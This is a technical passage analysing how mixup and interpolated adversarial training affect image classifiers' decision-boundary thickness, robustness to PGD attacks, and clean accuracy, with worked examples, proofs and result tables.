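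For a linear classifier with two classes, there is an exact formula. The classifier computes the score w·x + b and turns it into a probability with the logistic function. The score at which the gap equals *g* is ln((1 + g) / (1 − g)), which is 0 for a gap of 0 and ln 7, or 1.946, for a gap of 0.75. Along the shortest path across the boundary, the score changes by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, or weight norm. The thickness is therefore

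Θ = 1.946 / ‖w‖

The formula holds when the line is long enough to include both levels.

### Thicker boundary, same decisions

With weights (6, 8) and constant −7, the weight norm is 10, so the thickness is 0.19. Dividing all three numbers by 5 gives weights (1.2, 1.6) and constant −1.4. The weight norm is then 2 and the thickness is 0.97, five times as large.

The boundary has not moved. The new score is always one fifth of the old one, so it is zero at the same points and has the same sign everywhere else. For example, the input (1.1, 1.3) is at distance 1 from the boundary, so an attacker has to move it by 1 to change its class under either classifier. Only the confidence differs, with the probability of that class falling from 99.995% under the old classifier to 88% under the new one. Both classifiers make the same decision on every input, attacked or not, so they have the same robust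 accuracy under any attack that finds the worst allowed change.

Mixup's effect in the Gaussian setting is partly of this kind. Oh and Yun proved that with unlimited data, ordinary training and mixup find the same boundary, but the weight norm grows in proportion to κ with ordinary training and stays bounded with mixup. It stays bounded because the loss on a 50–50 blend of the two classes rises whenever the score is large in either direction. For well-separated classes, mixup's boundary is therefore much thicker than that of ordinary training, but exactly as robust.

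Deep networks are nonlinear, so a change in boundary thickness may come with a change in the boundary's position. But multiplying all of a network's final scores by a constant also changes the thickness, without changing any of its decisions. A thickness measurement should therefore be accompanied by a separate test of robustness.

### Thickness and robustness in experiments

Yang and colleagues first trained several standard architectures on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, in three ways: with mixup, with ordinary training, and with ordinary training but no weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Mixup gave the thickest boundaries and training without weight decay the thinnest, and the same order held on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as blur, noise and bad weather, also followed this order, with mixup highest.

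Mixup's thicker boundary did not protect a ResNet-18 against adversarial examples. The network had 96.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 2.0% accuracy under PGD-20 at an epsilon of 8.

They then tried to thicken the boundary in more directions with a method they call noisy mixup. In half of the blends, an image of pure random noise replaces one of the two photographs. The noise has its own label, "NONE", which becomes an eleventh class. The network learns to change its confidence gradually between a photograph and noise, as well as between two photographs.

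| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Mixup | Noisy mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Natural corruptions | 78.5% | 83.6% |
| Transfer attack, epsilon 8 | 46.3% | 78.0% |
| PGD-20, epsilon 4 | 6.3% | 25.7% |
| PGD-20, epsilon 8 | 2.0% | 11.7% |

Noisy mixup produced thicker boundaries than mixup and raised accuracy under PGD-20 by almost ten points. A control network also had the eleventh class, but its training never blended photographs with noise. Its accuracy under PGD-20 was 4.4%, so most of the gain came from the blending rather than the extra class.

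Even so, 11.7% is far below the roughly 44% that a similar network reaches with PGD training. On CIFAR-100, noisy mixup had only 1.5% accuracy under the same attack and lost six points of clean accuracy. Random noise exposes the network to some directions that photographs don't cover, but an attacker can choose the worst direction.

Thickness is a better guide to robustness among networks that all had adversarial training. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on CIFAR-10 and changed one setting at a time: the learning rate, two penalties on weight size, cutout (blanking out a square of each image), or when training stopped. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. The average margin, estimated in the direction of an attack, didn't distinguish the more robust networks from the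 less robust ones.

That last result is surprising because robust accuracy depends directly on how far images are from the boundary. The way the margin was estimated may be one reason. An average over all images can hide changes in the share whose margin exceeds epsilon. The attack used in the measurement also limits the Euclidean distance, while the robustness test limits the change to each pixel. The correlation with thickness is still useful, but it doesn't show that every way of thickening a boundary makes a network robust. For instance, penalties on the size of the weights can raise thickness just by lowering confidence, as in the linear example.

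### The proof about mixup and thickness

Yang and colleagues also proved that perfect mixup training maximizes the boundary's worst-case thickness. For a line between two images of different classes, they divide the range of the confidence gap, from −1 to 1, into windows of equal width, such as four windows of width 0.5. The gap falls within each window along some share of the line, and the smallest share is the worst-case thickness.

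The four shares can't add up to more than the whole line, so at least one window gets a quarter or less. If the gap changes at a constant rate, each window gets exactly a quarter, and no other function can make the smallest share larger. An ordinary network that switches abruptly may stay in the two outer windows for 98% of the line and in each inner window for only 1%.

The proof assumes two classes and a network that matches the blended label exactly at every point between every pair of training images. Real networks don't achieve this, and Yang and colleagues say it is unclear whether an approximate fit comes close to the best worst-case thickness. The solution also isn't unique. A network whose confidence gap zigzags several times between −1 and 1 can also have a quarter of the line in each window, but it has several boundaries instead of one and is easier to fool. Mixup discourages such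 zigzags because they don't match the labels, but high thickness along the line doesn't rule them out.

The proof also concerns lines between training images, while the experiments mostly measure thickness towards adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues chose that direction partly because an attack tends to find the nearest crossing, so extra zigzags in the boundary don't inflate the result. When they measured along lines between random training images, all of the thicknesses were much larger. Those lines usually cross the boundary at an angle, so a longer stretch of each line lies in the zone around it.

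### Tilt

A thick boundary also limits how far a linear classifier can tilt. Suppose there are only two training examples, (1, 0) in the positive class and (−1, 0) in the negative class. The boundary with the widest margin is vertical and lies at distance 1 from each example. If the score must be at least 1 for the positive example and at most −1 for the negative one, the first weight must be at least 1, but the second can have any value.

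If the weight norm is 1, the only possible weights are (1, 0), and the boundary doesn't tilt. With a norm of 2, the weights can be (1, 1.73), which tilts the boundary by 60 degrees and halves the margin. With a norm of 10, the tilt can reach 84 degrees, and the margin can fall to 0.1. Yang and colleagues proved more generally that, for linear classifiers that meet this requirement, the greatest possible tilt never increases as the boundary gets thicker.

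This limits only the worst case. The weights (10, 0) also have a norm of 10 but no tilt, so a thin boundary can be perfectly placed. For deep networks, Yang and colleagues compared the direction in which the confidence gap changes fastest with the direction from one training image to another. Among their adversarially trained networks, the two directions were more closely aligned in those with thicker boundaries.

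A made-up chessboard dataset shows how ordinary training can place a decision boundary badly. The two classes occupy alternate squares, 0.6 apart, and each square is also shifted slightly up or down in a third dimension. When the shifts were very small, the network learned the chessboard pattern, which leaves wide gaps between the classes. But as Yang and colleagues increased the shift from 0.01 to 0.08, the network abruptly switched to a simpler rule that used the third dimension, where a tiny movement is enough to change the class.

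### What follows for IAT

IAT combines the effects of PGD training and mixup. The two-pixel example from the description of the algorithm shows how they interact. The clean images were (0.8, 0.2) in class A and (0.3, 0.7) in class B, and the attack moved them to (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). All four points lie on one line, so the first pixel is enough to identify each one. This table gives the probability of class A that each kind of training favours at points on that line.

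| First pixel | PGD training | Clean blends | Attacked blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | no target | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.55 | no target | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | no target | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

PGD training sets no target between 0.4 and 0.7, so the network could change its answer anywhere in that range, however abruptly. Both kinds of blend place the boundary at 0.55, midway between the images, and encourage a gradual change. The change is steeper for blends of attacked images because those images are closer together. A network trained on both kinds would probably learn a slope between the two, with a thicker boundary than PGD training requires and a thinner one than mixup encourages.

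The disagreement should be milder with real photographs. If two images differ by 80 in some pixel and the attacks move each one 8 closer to the other, the difference falls only to 64. The blends also provide no training targets in most of the 3,072 dimensions around an image, so the boundary there depends mainly on the attacked images.

Yang and colleagues' proof allows the ends of each line to be adversarial examples, so it applies to a network that perfectly fits IAT's blends of adversarial examples. But as the table shows, a network can't always fit both those and the blends of clean examples.

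IAT's accuracies at different epsilons are the closest thing to a measurement of its margins. Accuracy at an epsilon of 5 is the share of images that are on the correct side of the boundary and more than 5 away from it, provided the attack finds every adversarial example within that distance. In Lamb and colleagues' tests of PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD, accuracy falls to 50% at an epsilon of about 6 for PGD training and both versions of IAT, so the typical margin is about the same for all three.

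The distribution around that middle value differs. With PGD training, 29.6% of the test images are on the correct side but within 5 of the boundary, compared with 34.9% with IAT and mixup. IAT's true margins are also somewhat shorter than these figures indicate, because AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for IAT that PGD misses.

IAT does better at small epsilons and worse at larger ones, which resembles the Gaussian example. Mixup may also move the boundary towards the clean optimum in a deep network, but the resemblance alone isn't enough to show that.

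IAT seems to differ most from PGD training in the curvature of the loss. When the loss is nearly linear, a one-step attack works almost as well as a long one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw this in their CIFAR-10 network at an epsilon of 4. Before fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 38.0% under FGSM to 0.2% under PGD-20. After fine-tuning, it fell only from 61.0% to 56.9%. For the wide networks of Lamb and colleagues, at an epsilon of 8, the same change of attack lowers accuracy by 13 points with PGD training and 21 points with IAT using mixup. The drop is larger for IAT in all eight comparisons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

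This suggests that the loss around each image is more curved with IAT than with PGD training, though much less than with ordinary training. The evidence is rough because an attack's success also depends on the margins, and IAT has more correctly classified images near the boundary. Still, it is some evidence that adding mixup to PGD training does not make everything smoother.

Theory for related methods gives some support to the idea that mixing widens margins. *Noisy Feature Mixup* (2021) combines Manifold Mixup with random noise and argues that this implicitly increases the margin. *NoisyMix* (2022) adds a penalty for predictions that change when an image is transformed, and reaches the same conclusion by arguing that training reduces the gradients of the network's score. But smaller gradients widen the margin only if the score doesn't shrink as much. In the linear example, cutting the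 weight norm from 10 to 2 reduces the gradient fivefold without changing the margin. Also, neither method trains on images attacked by PGD.

Measuring IAT's boundaries directly would not be difficult. Yang and colleagues mention IAT among earlier uses of mixup, but their experiments test mixup and adversarial training only separately. Their code for measuring thickness is public, and the method evaluates the network 128 times on each of 320 lines, which takes far less computation than training. For an informative comparison, researchers would need to train networks of the same architecture with IAT and with PGD training, bring them to the same average confidence before measuring thickness, and estimate the margins using attacks as varied as those in AutoAttack.

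## Why might mixing keep the robustness that PGD training gives?

Lamb and colleagues proved a bound that suggests why mixing keeps the robustness. Roughly, IAT's loss on blends of attacked images is at least as high as the loss on the unblended images under a slightly stronger attack, so training that makes the loss on the blends low also keeps the loss under the stronger attack low. The argument is sound for a linear classifier, but it is only suggestive for the networks in the experiments, because they break several of its assumptions and the added attack strength may be tiny.

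### Mixup and small attacks

The proof extends one for mixup without adversarial training by Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (a different team from the one that introduced mixup). They considered two classes, labelled 1 and 0. The network computes a score f(x), which is positive for class 1, and turns it into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). The cross-entropy loss is then

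ℓ(f, y) = log(1 + e^f) − y·f

They approximated both the mixup loss and the loss under an attack of limited Euclidean length by expanding them around each training image. The approximate mixup loss was at least as large as the approximate loss under attack, so a low mixup loss implies a low loss under such attacks.

Zhang and colleagues claimed only that mixup protects against small attacks, which tend to take a single step. This fits the finding that mixup helps against FGSM but hardly at all against PGD. They left combining mixup with adversarial training to future work. One of them, Kenji Kawaguchi, also co-wrote the 2022 IAT paper. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) still gives their bound as the theoretical explanation for mixup's robustness.

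### Replacing blended labels with whole ones

The proof for IAT starts by rewriting the mixed adversarial loss, L_a. As with mixup, the loss on a blend x̃ is a weighted sum of the losses for the two original labels:

ℓ(f(x̃), λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ) = λ·ℓ(f(x̃), yᵢ) + (1 − λ)·ℓ(f(x̃), yⱼ)

The trainer could label a blend at random, as a cat 70% of the time and a ship 30% of the time, instead of giving it the label 70% cat and 30% ship. The average loss would be the same.

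Now take only the blends that end up with the cat's label. The cat is more likely to supply the label when it has a large weight, so large weights are over-represented in this group. With the α of 1 that IAT uses for mixup, every weight is equally likely at first, but within this group the cat's weight has density 2λ and averages 2/3. For other values of α, the weight follows a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution instead of Beta(α, α). From here on, E means an average over this new distribution. The loss becomes

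L_a = average over i, r and λ of ℓ( f(λx̂ᵢ + (1 − λ)r), yᵢ )

Here x̂ᵢ is an attacked training image and r is another attacked training image, chosen at random. IAT therefore trains on each attacked image with its own whole label, after moving the image an average of one third of the way towards another random one. Blending shrinks the attacks, but this also looks less serious now, because a blend keeps on average two-thirds of the attack on the image whose label it carries. The other image's attack may cancel some of that.

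### Expanding the loss

The second step approximates the loss for short moves. If the image has gone a fraction t = 1 − λ of the way to r, the loss is roughly its starting value, plus t times its slope, plus ½t² times its curvature along that line. Averaging over all the images gives Lemma 1 of the IAT paper. For two classes, it is

L_a = average of ℓ(f(x̂ᵢ), yᵢ) + G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + remainder

G₁ = E[1 − λ] × average of (pᵢ − yᵢ) · ∇f(x̂ᵢ)·(r̄ − x̂ᵢ)

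G₂ = ½ E[(1 − λ)²] × average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · ( ∇f(x̂ᵢ)·(r − x̂ᵢ) )²

G₃ = ½ E[(1 − λ)²] × average of (pᵢ − yᵢ) · (r − x̂ᵢ)ᵀ ∇²f(x̂ᵢ) (r − x̂ᵢ)

The gradient ∇f measures how the score changes with each pixel, ∇²f is the matrix of its second derivatives, and r̄ is the average of all the attacked images. The first term is the loss that PGD training minimises, so mixing keeps that loss and adds other terms to it. G₁ is the effect of moving each image towards the average image. G₂ penalises scores that change steeply between images, and G₃ depends on how much the score curves.

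### The extra perturbation

Theorem 1 adds four assumptions. The network classifies every attacked training image correctly, the attacked images average to zero (r̄ = 0), the score has no curvature at each attacked image (∇²f = 0), and the score equals the gradient times the image, f(x̂ᵢ) = ∇f(x̂ᵢ)·x̂ᵢ. G₃ then disappears, and G₁ simplifies to

G₁ = E[1 − λ] × average of |yᵢ − pᵢ| · |f(x̂ᵢ)|

This can't be negative, because moving a correctly classified image towards the average brings its score closer to zero and raises its loss. An attacker can also raise the loss by moving the image a distance ε against the gradient, which to first order adds |yᵢ − pᵢ| · ‖∇f(x̂ᵢ)‖ · ε. The attack and the blending therefore have the same first-order effect when ε = E[1 − λ] · |f(x̂ᵢ)| / ‖∇f(x̂ᵢ)‖. G₂ is at least as large as the second-order effect of the same attack.

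The theorem expresses this distance, or a slightly smaller one, as

ε_mix = R × c × E[1 − λ] × √d

The number of pixel values is d. The constant c is a size that every attacked image reaches, measured as the root mean square of its pixel values. R is the alignment between the image and the gradient, the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles, and it differs from image to image. Lamb and colleagues conclude that

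L_a ≥ average over i of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_mix of ℓ( f(x̂ᵢ + δ), yᵢ ) ] + error terms

The image x̂ᵢ already contains the PGD perturbation, and δ is added to it.

For example, suppose an attacked image has the centred pixel values (2, 1), belongs to class 1, and has the score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The score's gradient, (0.6, 0.8), has length 1, so the image is at distance 2 from the boundary. The image vector has length 2.24, so R is 2 / 2.24, or 0.89. With α = 1, the extra perturbation has length ⅓ × 2.24 × 0.89 = 0.67. Moving the image that far against the gradient lowers the score from 2 to 1.33 and raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.23. Moving it a third of the way to the average image, to (1.33, 0.67), lowers the score by the same amount.

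This shows how random blends can substitute for a worst-case attack. A linear classifier's output depends only on the score, so a drop in the score has the same effect whether blending faded the image towards the average or an attacker chose the best direction. In a deep network the effects can differ, because an attack may find a direction that changes the score steeply but that no blend follows.

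For a classifier that is linear everywhere, the bound holds without error terms. The loss is a convex function of the score, so its average over many scores is at least the loss at the average score. The other images average to zero, so with α = 1 the average score of the blends is two-thirds of the original score. The extra perturbation also reduces the score to two-thirds of the original.

Other theory on mixing and adversarial training is also limited to linear classifiers. Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Learning Fair Robustness via Domain Mixup*, studied mixing images of the same class and then training adversarially on the mixtures. They proved that this can reduce differences in robustness between classes, which is a separate question from whether IAT keeps the robustness of PGD training.

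### A third of the way to the boundary

The ratio |f| / ‖∇f‖ estimates the distance to the decision boundary by treating the network as linear. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) showed that this estimate equals the length of the image times R in a network that meets the theorem's assumptions. With α = 1, the extra perturbation is therefore at most a third of the estimated distance from the attacked image to the boundary.

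The extra protection is thus proportional to the robustness the network already has. In the ImageNet networks of Rahmati and colleagues, DeepFool needed changes about 17 times as large to fool the adversarially trained network as the ordinary one. These changes were measured from clean images, and the networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions, but the difference illustrates why mixup might protect an adversarially trained network far more than an ordinary one.

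Etmann and colleagues found some support for this in real networks. They fine-tuned a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, penalizing the size of its gradients with different strengths to produce networks of varying robustness. The median alignment (R times the length of the image) rose with the median distance an attack needed. On MNIST, the alignment rose at first and then levelled off.

### The size for CIFAR-10

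For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is 55.4. This table gives the size of the extra perturbation for three values of α, along with the averages that appear in the proof.

| α | E[1 − λ] | E[(1 − λ)²] | E[(1 − λ)³] | Extra perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.078 | 13.9 × R × c |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 18.5 × R × c |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.114 | 22.2 × R × c |

R may be very small, which would offset the factor of 18.5. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of 1/√d, or 0.018. If the gradient were no better aligned with the image than two random directions are with each other, R would cancel the √d and the extra perturbation would be only c/3.

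Suppose c is 60 on the usual 255 scale, with pixel values measured from their average. An R of 0.018 then gives an extra perturbation of length 20, compared with 443 for a PGD attack that changes every pixel value by 8. Spread evenly over the image, the extra perturbation would change each value by 0.36. With an R of 0.1, it would change each value by 2, a quarter of the epsilon used in training. The extra perturbation could thus be negligible or quite useful, depending on R, which Lamb and colleagues do not report for their networks.

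Zhang and colleagues measured R in a small ReLU network trained on 100 artificial examples with ten dimensions each. The smallest R rose from 0.00002 to 0.06 during training, and several examples ended above 0.8. But random directions in ten dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.32, so high values are much easier to reach on this data than on photographs.

They also gave a reason to expect R to grow. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further by making its scores larger, and in their setting the size of a score is ‖∇f‖ × ‖x‖ × R. But it can also do this by increasing the gradient, which leaves R unchanged. For logistic regression, they proved that the protected radius has a lower bound that doesn't shrink as the training set grows, provided the possible solutions don't point in all directions.

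### Do the assumptions hold?

The assumption that the network classifies all attacked training images correctly is plausible late in training. Raghunathan and colleagues pointed out that the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network does this, and Lamb and colleagues argue that training error reaches zero in many practical cases. The assumption is less certain for a network trained with IAT, which also has to fit the blends, and it is false early in training.

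Mixing has the opposite first-order effect on a misclassified image. If an image of class 1 has a score of −2, its loss is 2.13. Moving it a third of the way to the average raises the score to −1.33 and lowers the loss to 1.57. Mixing therefore makes the image easier to classify, so the loss no longer approximates the loss under a stronger attack.

The theorem's assumption of a zero average is a milder problem. The theorem requires the average over all images to be zero at each pixel position, but Lamb and colleagues standardised each image separately, which only makes the pixel values within each image average to zero. If photographs tend to be brighter at the top, for instance, the average image is still not zero. Subtracting the average image from every input would fix this, but the theorem would then require the network to give the average image a score of exactly zero.

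The assumption that the score equals the gradient times the image is harder to defend. Lamb and colleagues write that deep networks satisfy it if they use max-pooling and ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. This is true of the networks that Zhang and colleagues defined, in which doubling the input doubles the score. But most networks also add constants, called bias terms, between their layers. Etmann and colleagues proved that the score then equals the gradient times the image plus a term for the biases. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) confirms that the averages stored by batch normalisation also count as biases. Both networks in the IAT experiments use batch normalisation, so the assumption generally fails for them.

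With a bias, mixing can make an image easier to classify. Suppose the score is 5 − 2x and the one-pixel image x = 1 has class 1. The score is 3, which is correct, but the gradient times the image is −2. Moving the image a third of the way to zero raises the score to 3.67, although an attacker could still fool the network by increasing x. Biases don't always have this effect. Mixing still raises the loss to first order when the gradient times the image has the same sign as the score, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the signs match.

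The theorem also applies only to two-class problems with blending at the input, while CIFAR-10 has ten classes and Manifold Mixup can blend in hidden layers.

The result also depends on the loss. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) analyses mixup for linear regression with squared error. With α = 1, the mixup loss is two-thirds of the ordinary loss plus a third of the squared average error. A model with an intercept can make the average error zero, so the same weights minimise both losses and mixup adds no robustness. IAT's cross-entropy loss behaves differently, but this example shows that mixing does not by itself make a model robust.

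### Is the remainder small?

Lamb and colleagues treat the remainder as order (1 − λ)³ and consider it close to zero because λ tends to be close to 1. As an example, they use α = 0.5, for which λ exceeds 0.9 in 40% of cases under the new distribution. But their mixup experiments used α = 1, for which λ exceeds 0.9 in 19% of cases.

With α = 1, the average of (1 − λ)³ is 0.1, compared with 0.167 for the squared term that the proof keeps, so the error isn't negligible. A smaller α wouldn't help, because it makes blending rarer and shrinks the useful terms together with the error. With α = 0.5, the cubed average is 0.078 and the squared average is 0.125, so the ratio between them is slightly higher than with α = 1.

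The remainder also contains a multiplier that the theorem doesn't limit. The multiplier vanishes as the blend approaches the original image, but it could be large when the blend is a third of the way to another image. To see how much this can matter, suppose a linear classifier has only two attacked images, one from each class, with equal and opposite scores, and α is 1.

| Size of score | Exact L_a | Second-order approximation | Loss after the extra perturbation |
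|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 0.278 | 0.164 | 0.127 |
| 6 | 0.320 | 0.022 | 0.018 |

The approximation is very accurate while the classifier is unsure but very poor once it is confident. The bound still holds in every row, because for a linear classifier the omitted part can only raise L_a above the loss after the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues found that the exact and approximate losses stayed close when they trained logistic regression and a two-layer network on a simple two-dimensional dataset.

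In a deep network, the omitted part is not guaranteed to be positive. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and ∇²f is zero inside each one. But Etmann and colleagues note that the linear piece around an image usually ends before the nearest decision boundary. A blend a third of the way to another photograph will normally lie many pieces away, so the slope at the original image is little help in predicting the score there.

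*GenLabel* (Sohn, Shang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which mixup reduces robustness. Three training points lie on a line, with class 1 at −1 and +1 and class 2 at 0. An equal blend of the two outer points lands on the middle one but is labelled class 1. Mixing every pair gives a classifier with a margin of 7/16, while mixing only points of different classes gives 1/2, the largest possible. The theorem doesn't apply here, because a score that equals the gradient times the input is always zero at the middle point. Sohn and colleagues mainly studied low-dimensional data, where such collisions are more likely than among photographs.

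### From training loss to robust accuracy

Even if every assumption held, the theorem alone wouldn't establish Lamb and colleagues' conclusion that mixing doesn't weaken adversarial training. It bounds the loss under attack by L_a, which is informative only when L_a is low, and blended labels prevent L_a from getting very low. With two equally common classes and α = 1, even a perfect fit leaves L_a at 0.25, because the right prediction for a blend is uncertain. A loss of 0.25 on a single image corresponds to 78% confidence in the correct class. PGD training minimises the loss on attacked images directly and can push it well below 0.25.

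The extra perturbation can't improve accuracy on the training images either. The theorem assumes the network classifies all of them correctly under attack, and moving a third of the way to the boundary doesn't change any labels. The bound limits how much confidence the network loses.

Robust accuracy is measured on new images, where it is much lower than on training images. The PGD-trained network classifies every attacked training image correctly but has only about 46% accuracy under PGD-20 on test images. A change in how well robustness generalises to new images could easily affect robust accuracy more than a small extra perturbation during training. Lamb and colleagues' separate theorems about generalisation are more relevant to clean accuracy.

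The bound also depends on the attack. In the theorem, x̂ᵢ is the worst image within epsilon, but IAT uses the image found by seven steps of PGD. The proof doesn't require x̂ᵢ to be the worst image, so the inequality still applies to the PGD images. But it then covers only a small region around each of them, and the rest of the box may contain adversarial examples that PGD missed. AutoAttack searches for such examples, so IAT's larger loss of accuracy under AutoAttack is compatible with the theorem.

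## Why does clean accuracy recover?

Clean accuracy recovers because of the mixing itself, which is the only difference between Lamb and colleagues' IAT networks and their PGD-trained baselines. How mixing does this is less clear. They propose that mixed examples act as extra training data, that mixing makes a network compress its features, and that it keeps the weights small. Most of the evidence for the last two explanations is correlational.

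### Blends as extra data

If PGD training lacks data, blends could replace some of the missing examples. In Raghunathan and colleagues' staircase function, the right output is the nearest whole number, so an input of 2.2 should give 2. If the training set contains only the inputs 1 and 3, an equal blend gives the input 2 the label 2, which is correct and fills a gap in the data. A 90–10 blend gives the input 1.2 the label 1.2, although the right output is 1. Mixup therefore supplies the overall slope but gives slightly wrong labels to blends near the original examples.

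Clean accuracy recovers because mixing assumes that labels change gradually from one class to another. New examples alone don't guarantee an improvement. In the staircase problem, adding random perturbations of the training points made predictions worse when data were scarce. In the original mixup experiments, blending two images from the same class also created new examples but didn't raise clean accuracy.

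IAT's results also look different from those of training on more photographs. When Raghunathan and colleagues added photographs to PGD training, accuracy under PGD-20 rose even more than clean accuracy, whereas IAT with mixup raised only clean accuracy on a similar network. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that on three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. If blends worked like photographs, a gain in clean accuracy as large as IAT's should therefore come with a gain in robustness.

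Mixup may instead help a network learn more from the images it already has. *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (2023) analyses a two-layer convolutional network on data in which most images contain common features and a few contain rare ones. With ordinary training, the network fits those few images by memorising their noise and never learns the rare features. Mixup blends common and rare features together, so the network learns the rare ones faster because it learns the common ones quickly. Most of the benefit arises early in training. The analysis does not cover adversarial attacks, but it suggests a test for IAT. If the same mechanism applies, blending only early in training should recover most of the clean accuracy.

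### The random-label probe

The second explanation concerns features, the numbers that a network's inner layers compute for each image. According to one theory of deep learning, networks do better on new images when their features discard details irrelevant to the label. Lamb and colleagues call this compression and measured it with random labels.

The researchers froze each trained network, gave 10,000 images random labels of 0 or 1, and trained a small two-layer network to predict those labels from the features. The labels are unrelated to the images' content, so this probe can succeed only by telling individual images apart. If all images of a class had identical features, the probe would have to give them the same answer, and with ten classes of 1,000 images each it could get only about 51% right. If the features keep a lot of detail about each image, it can approach 100%. A low score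 therefore indicates compressed features.

| Training | Random labels the probe fits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.08% |
| PGD training | 97.00% |
| Manifold Mixup | 64.17% |
| IAT with Manifold Mixup | 71.00% |

By this measure, PGD training makes features slightly less compressed, and mixing makes them much more compressed, with or without attacks. But the scores don't track clean accuracy well. IAT's features are far more compressed than those of the ordinary network, which has higher clean accuracy. The scale of the features could also affect the scores, because the probe trained for 200 passes with fixed settings and would learn more slowly from features with small values.

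### Soft rank

Lamb and colleagues also measured how many directions each class's features spread in. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, with a 30-unit layer after the first hidden layer, and computed the singular values of that layer's features for each digit. Each singular value measures the spread in one direction. The soft rank is the sum of the singular values divided by the largest, so values of 10, 5 and 5 give a soft rank of 2. Features that vary in only one direction have a soft rank of 1.

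| Training | Average soft rank | Range over the ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 | 2.9–3.7 |
| Manifold Mixup | 2.4 | 1.9–2.8 |
| FGSM training | 3.9 | 2.9–4.8 |
| PGD training | 5.4 | 3.9–6.8 |

The measurements, like the probe, indicate that PGD training spreads features out and Manifold Mixup compresses them. They don't include an IAT network, so they can't show that IAT reverses the effect of PGD training.

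MNIST is also a poor dataset for finding a link between soft rank and clean accuracy. PGD training raised the average soft rank by 65%, but it lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network by only 0.4 points and slightly raised that of Raghunathan and colleagues' network. A higher soft rank evidently doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy.

### Does compression improve accuracy?

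In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) changed compression directly to test its effect. They gave each training image a fixed random label and attached an extra layer that learned to predict that label from the network's features. They penalised the rest of the network whenever this layer predicted the labels correctly, which pushed the network to discard details of individual images.

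The ImageNet experiment used a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Without the penalty, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels. The best penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. In a control, the random labels were reshuffled on every pass so that the network couldn't memorise them, and the gain disappeared. This is causal evidence that discarding details can improve accuracy.

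On CIFAR-100, however, even a weak penalty lowered the test accuracy of a wide residual network. A vision transformer also lost accuracy, so the difference seems to come from the dataset. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorising details helps when there are few images but hurts when there are many. In support of this, the penalty stopped helping when they trained on small subsets of ImageNet. Part of the loss on CIFAR-100 also arises because its test set contains near-copies of training images, so memorisation raises test accuracy.

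These results weaken the compression account of IAT. Lamb and colleagues found that IAT with mixup raised the clean accuracy of WideResNet28-10 on CIFAR-100 from 59.2% to 66.6%, a larger gain than on CIFAR-10. If forced compression lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100, it is probably not the main source of IAT's gain there. The comparison is indirect, because Becker and colleagues trained without attacks and used a smaller network. They also found that mixup lowers the random-label score but leaves substantial memorisation even with α = 10.

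By another measure, adversarial training compresses features. In *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020) found that it reduces Fisher information, which measures how much the features change, relative to noise, when the pixels change slightly. They attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the network using too little information about the image, whereas Lamb and colleagues suspect that its features keep too much.

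Both measurements can be right. Dividing every feature by 10 leaves the soft rank unchanged, and a probe with enough training could still tell the images apart. But if the noise stays the same, Fisher information falls a hundredfold because the noise now hides most of the small differences. Adversarially trained features may hold a lot of detail that the classifier barely uses.

Terzi and colleagues found evidence of such unused detail. They took 50-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained a new final layer to read house numbers from SVHN. The new layer reached 58.3% accuracy with features from an adversarially trained network and 36.6% with features from an ordinary one. This supports the observation that adversarial training preserves more detail, but it doesn't show that the detail lowers clean accuracy.

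### The generalisation bounds

The third explanation starts from theorems that bound how far the clean loss on new images can exceed the training loss. Theorem 3 covers training on clean and attacked images without blending. The main term in its bound is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available functions could fit random labels. Another term shrinks as the training set grows, and the bound is lower the more attacks raise the training loss.

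Theorem 2 gives the corresponding limit for IAT, which subtracts the average of G₁, G₂ and G₃. These terms describe how blending changes the loss on clean and attacked images. Lamb and colleagues consider this subtraction an advantage of IAT whenever the sum of the terms is positive.

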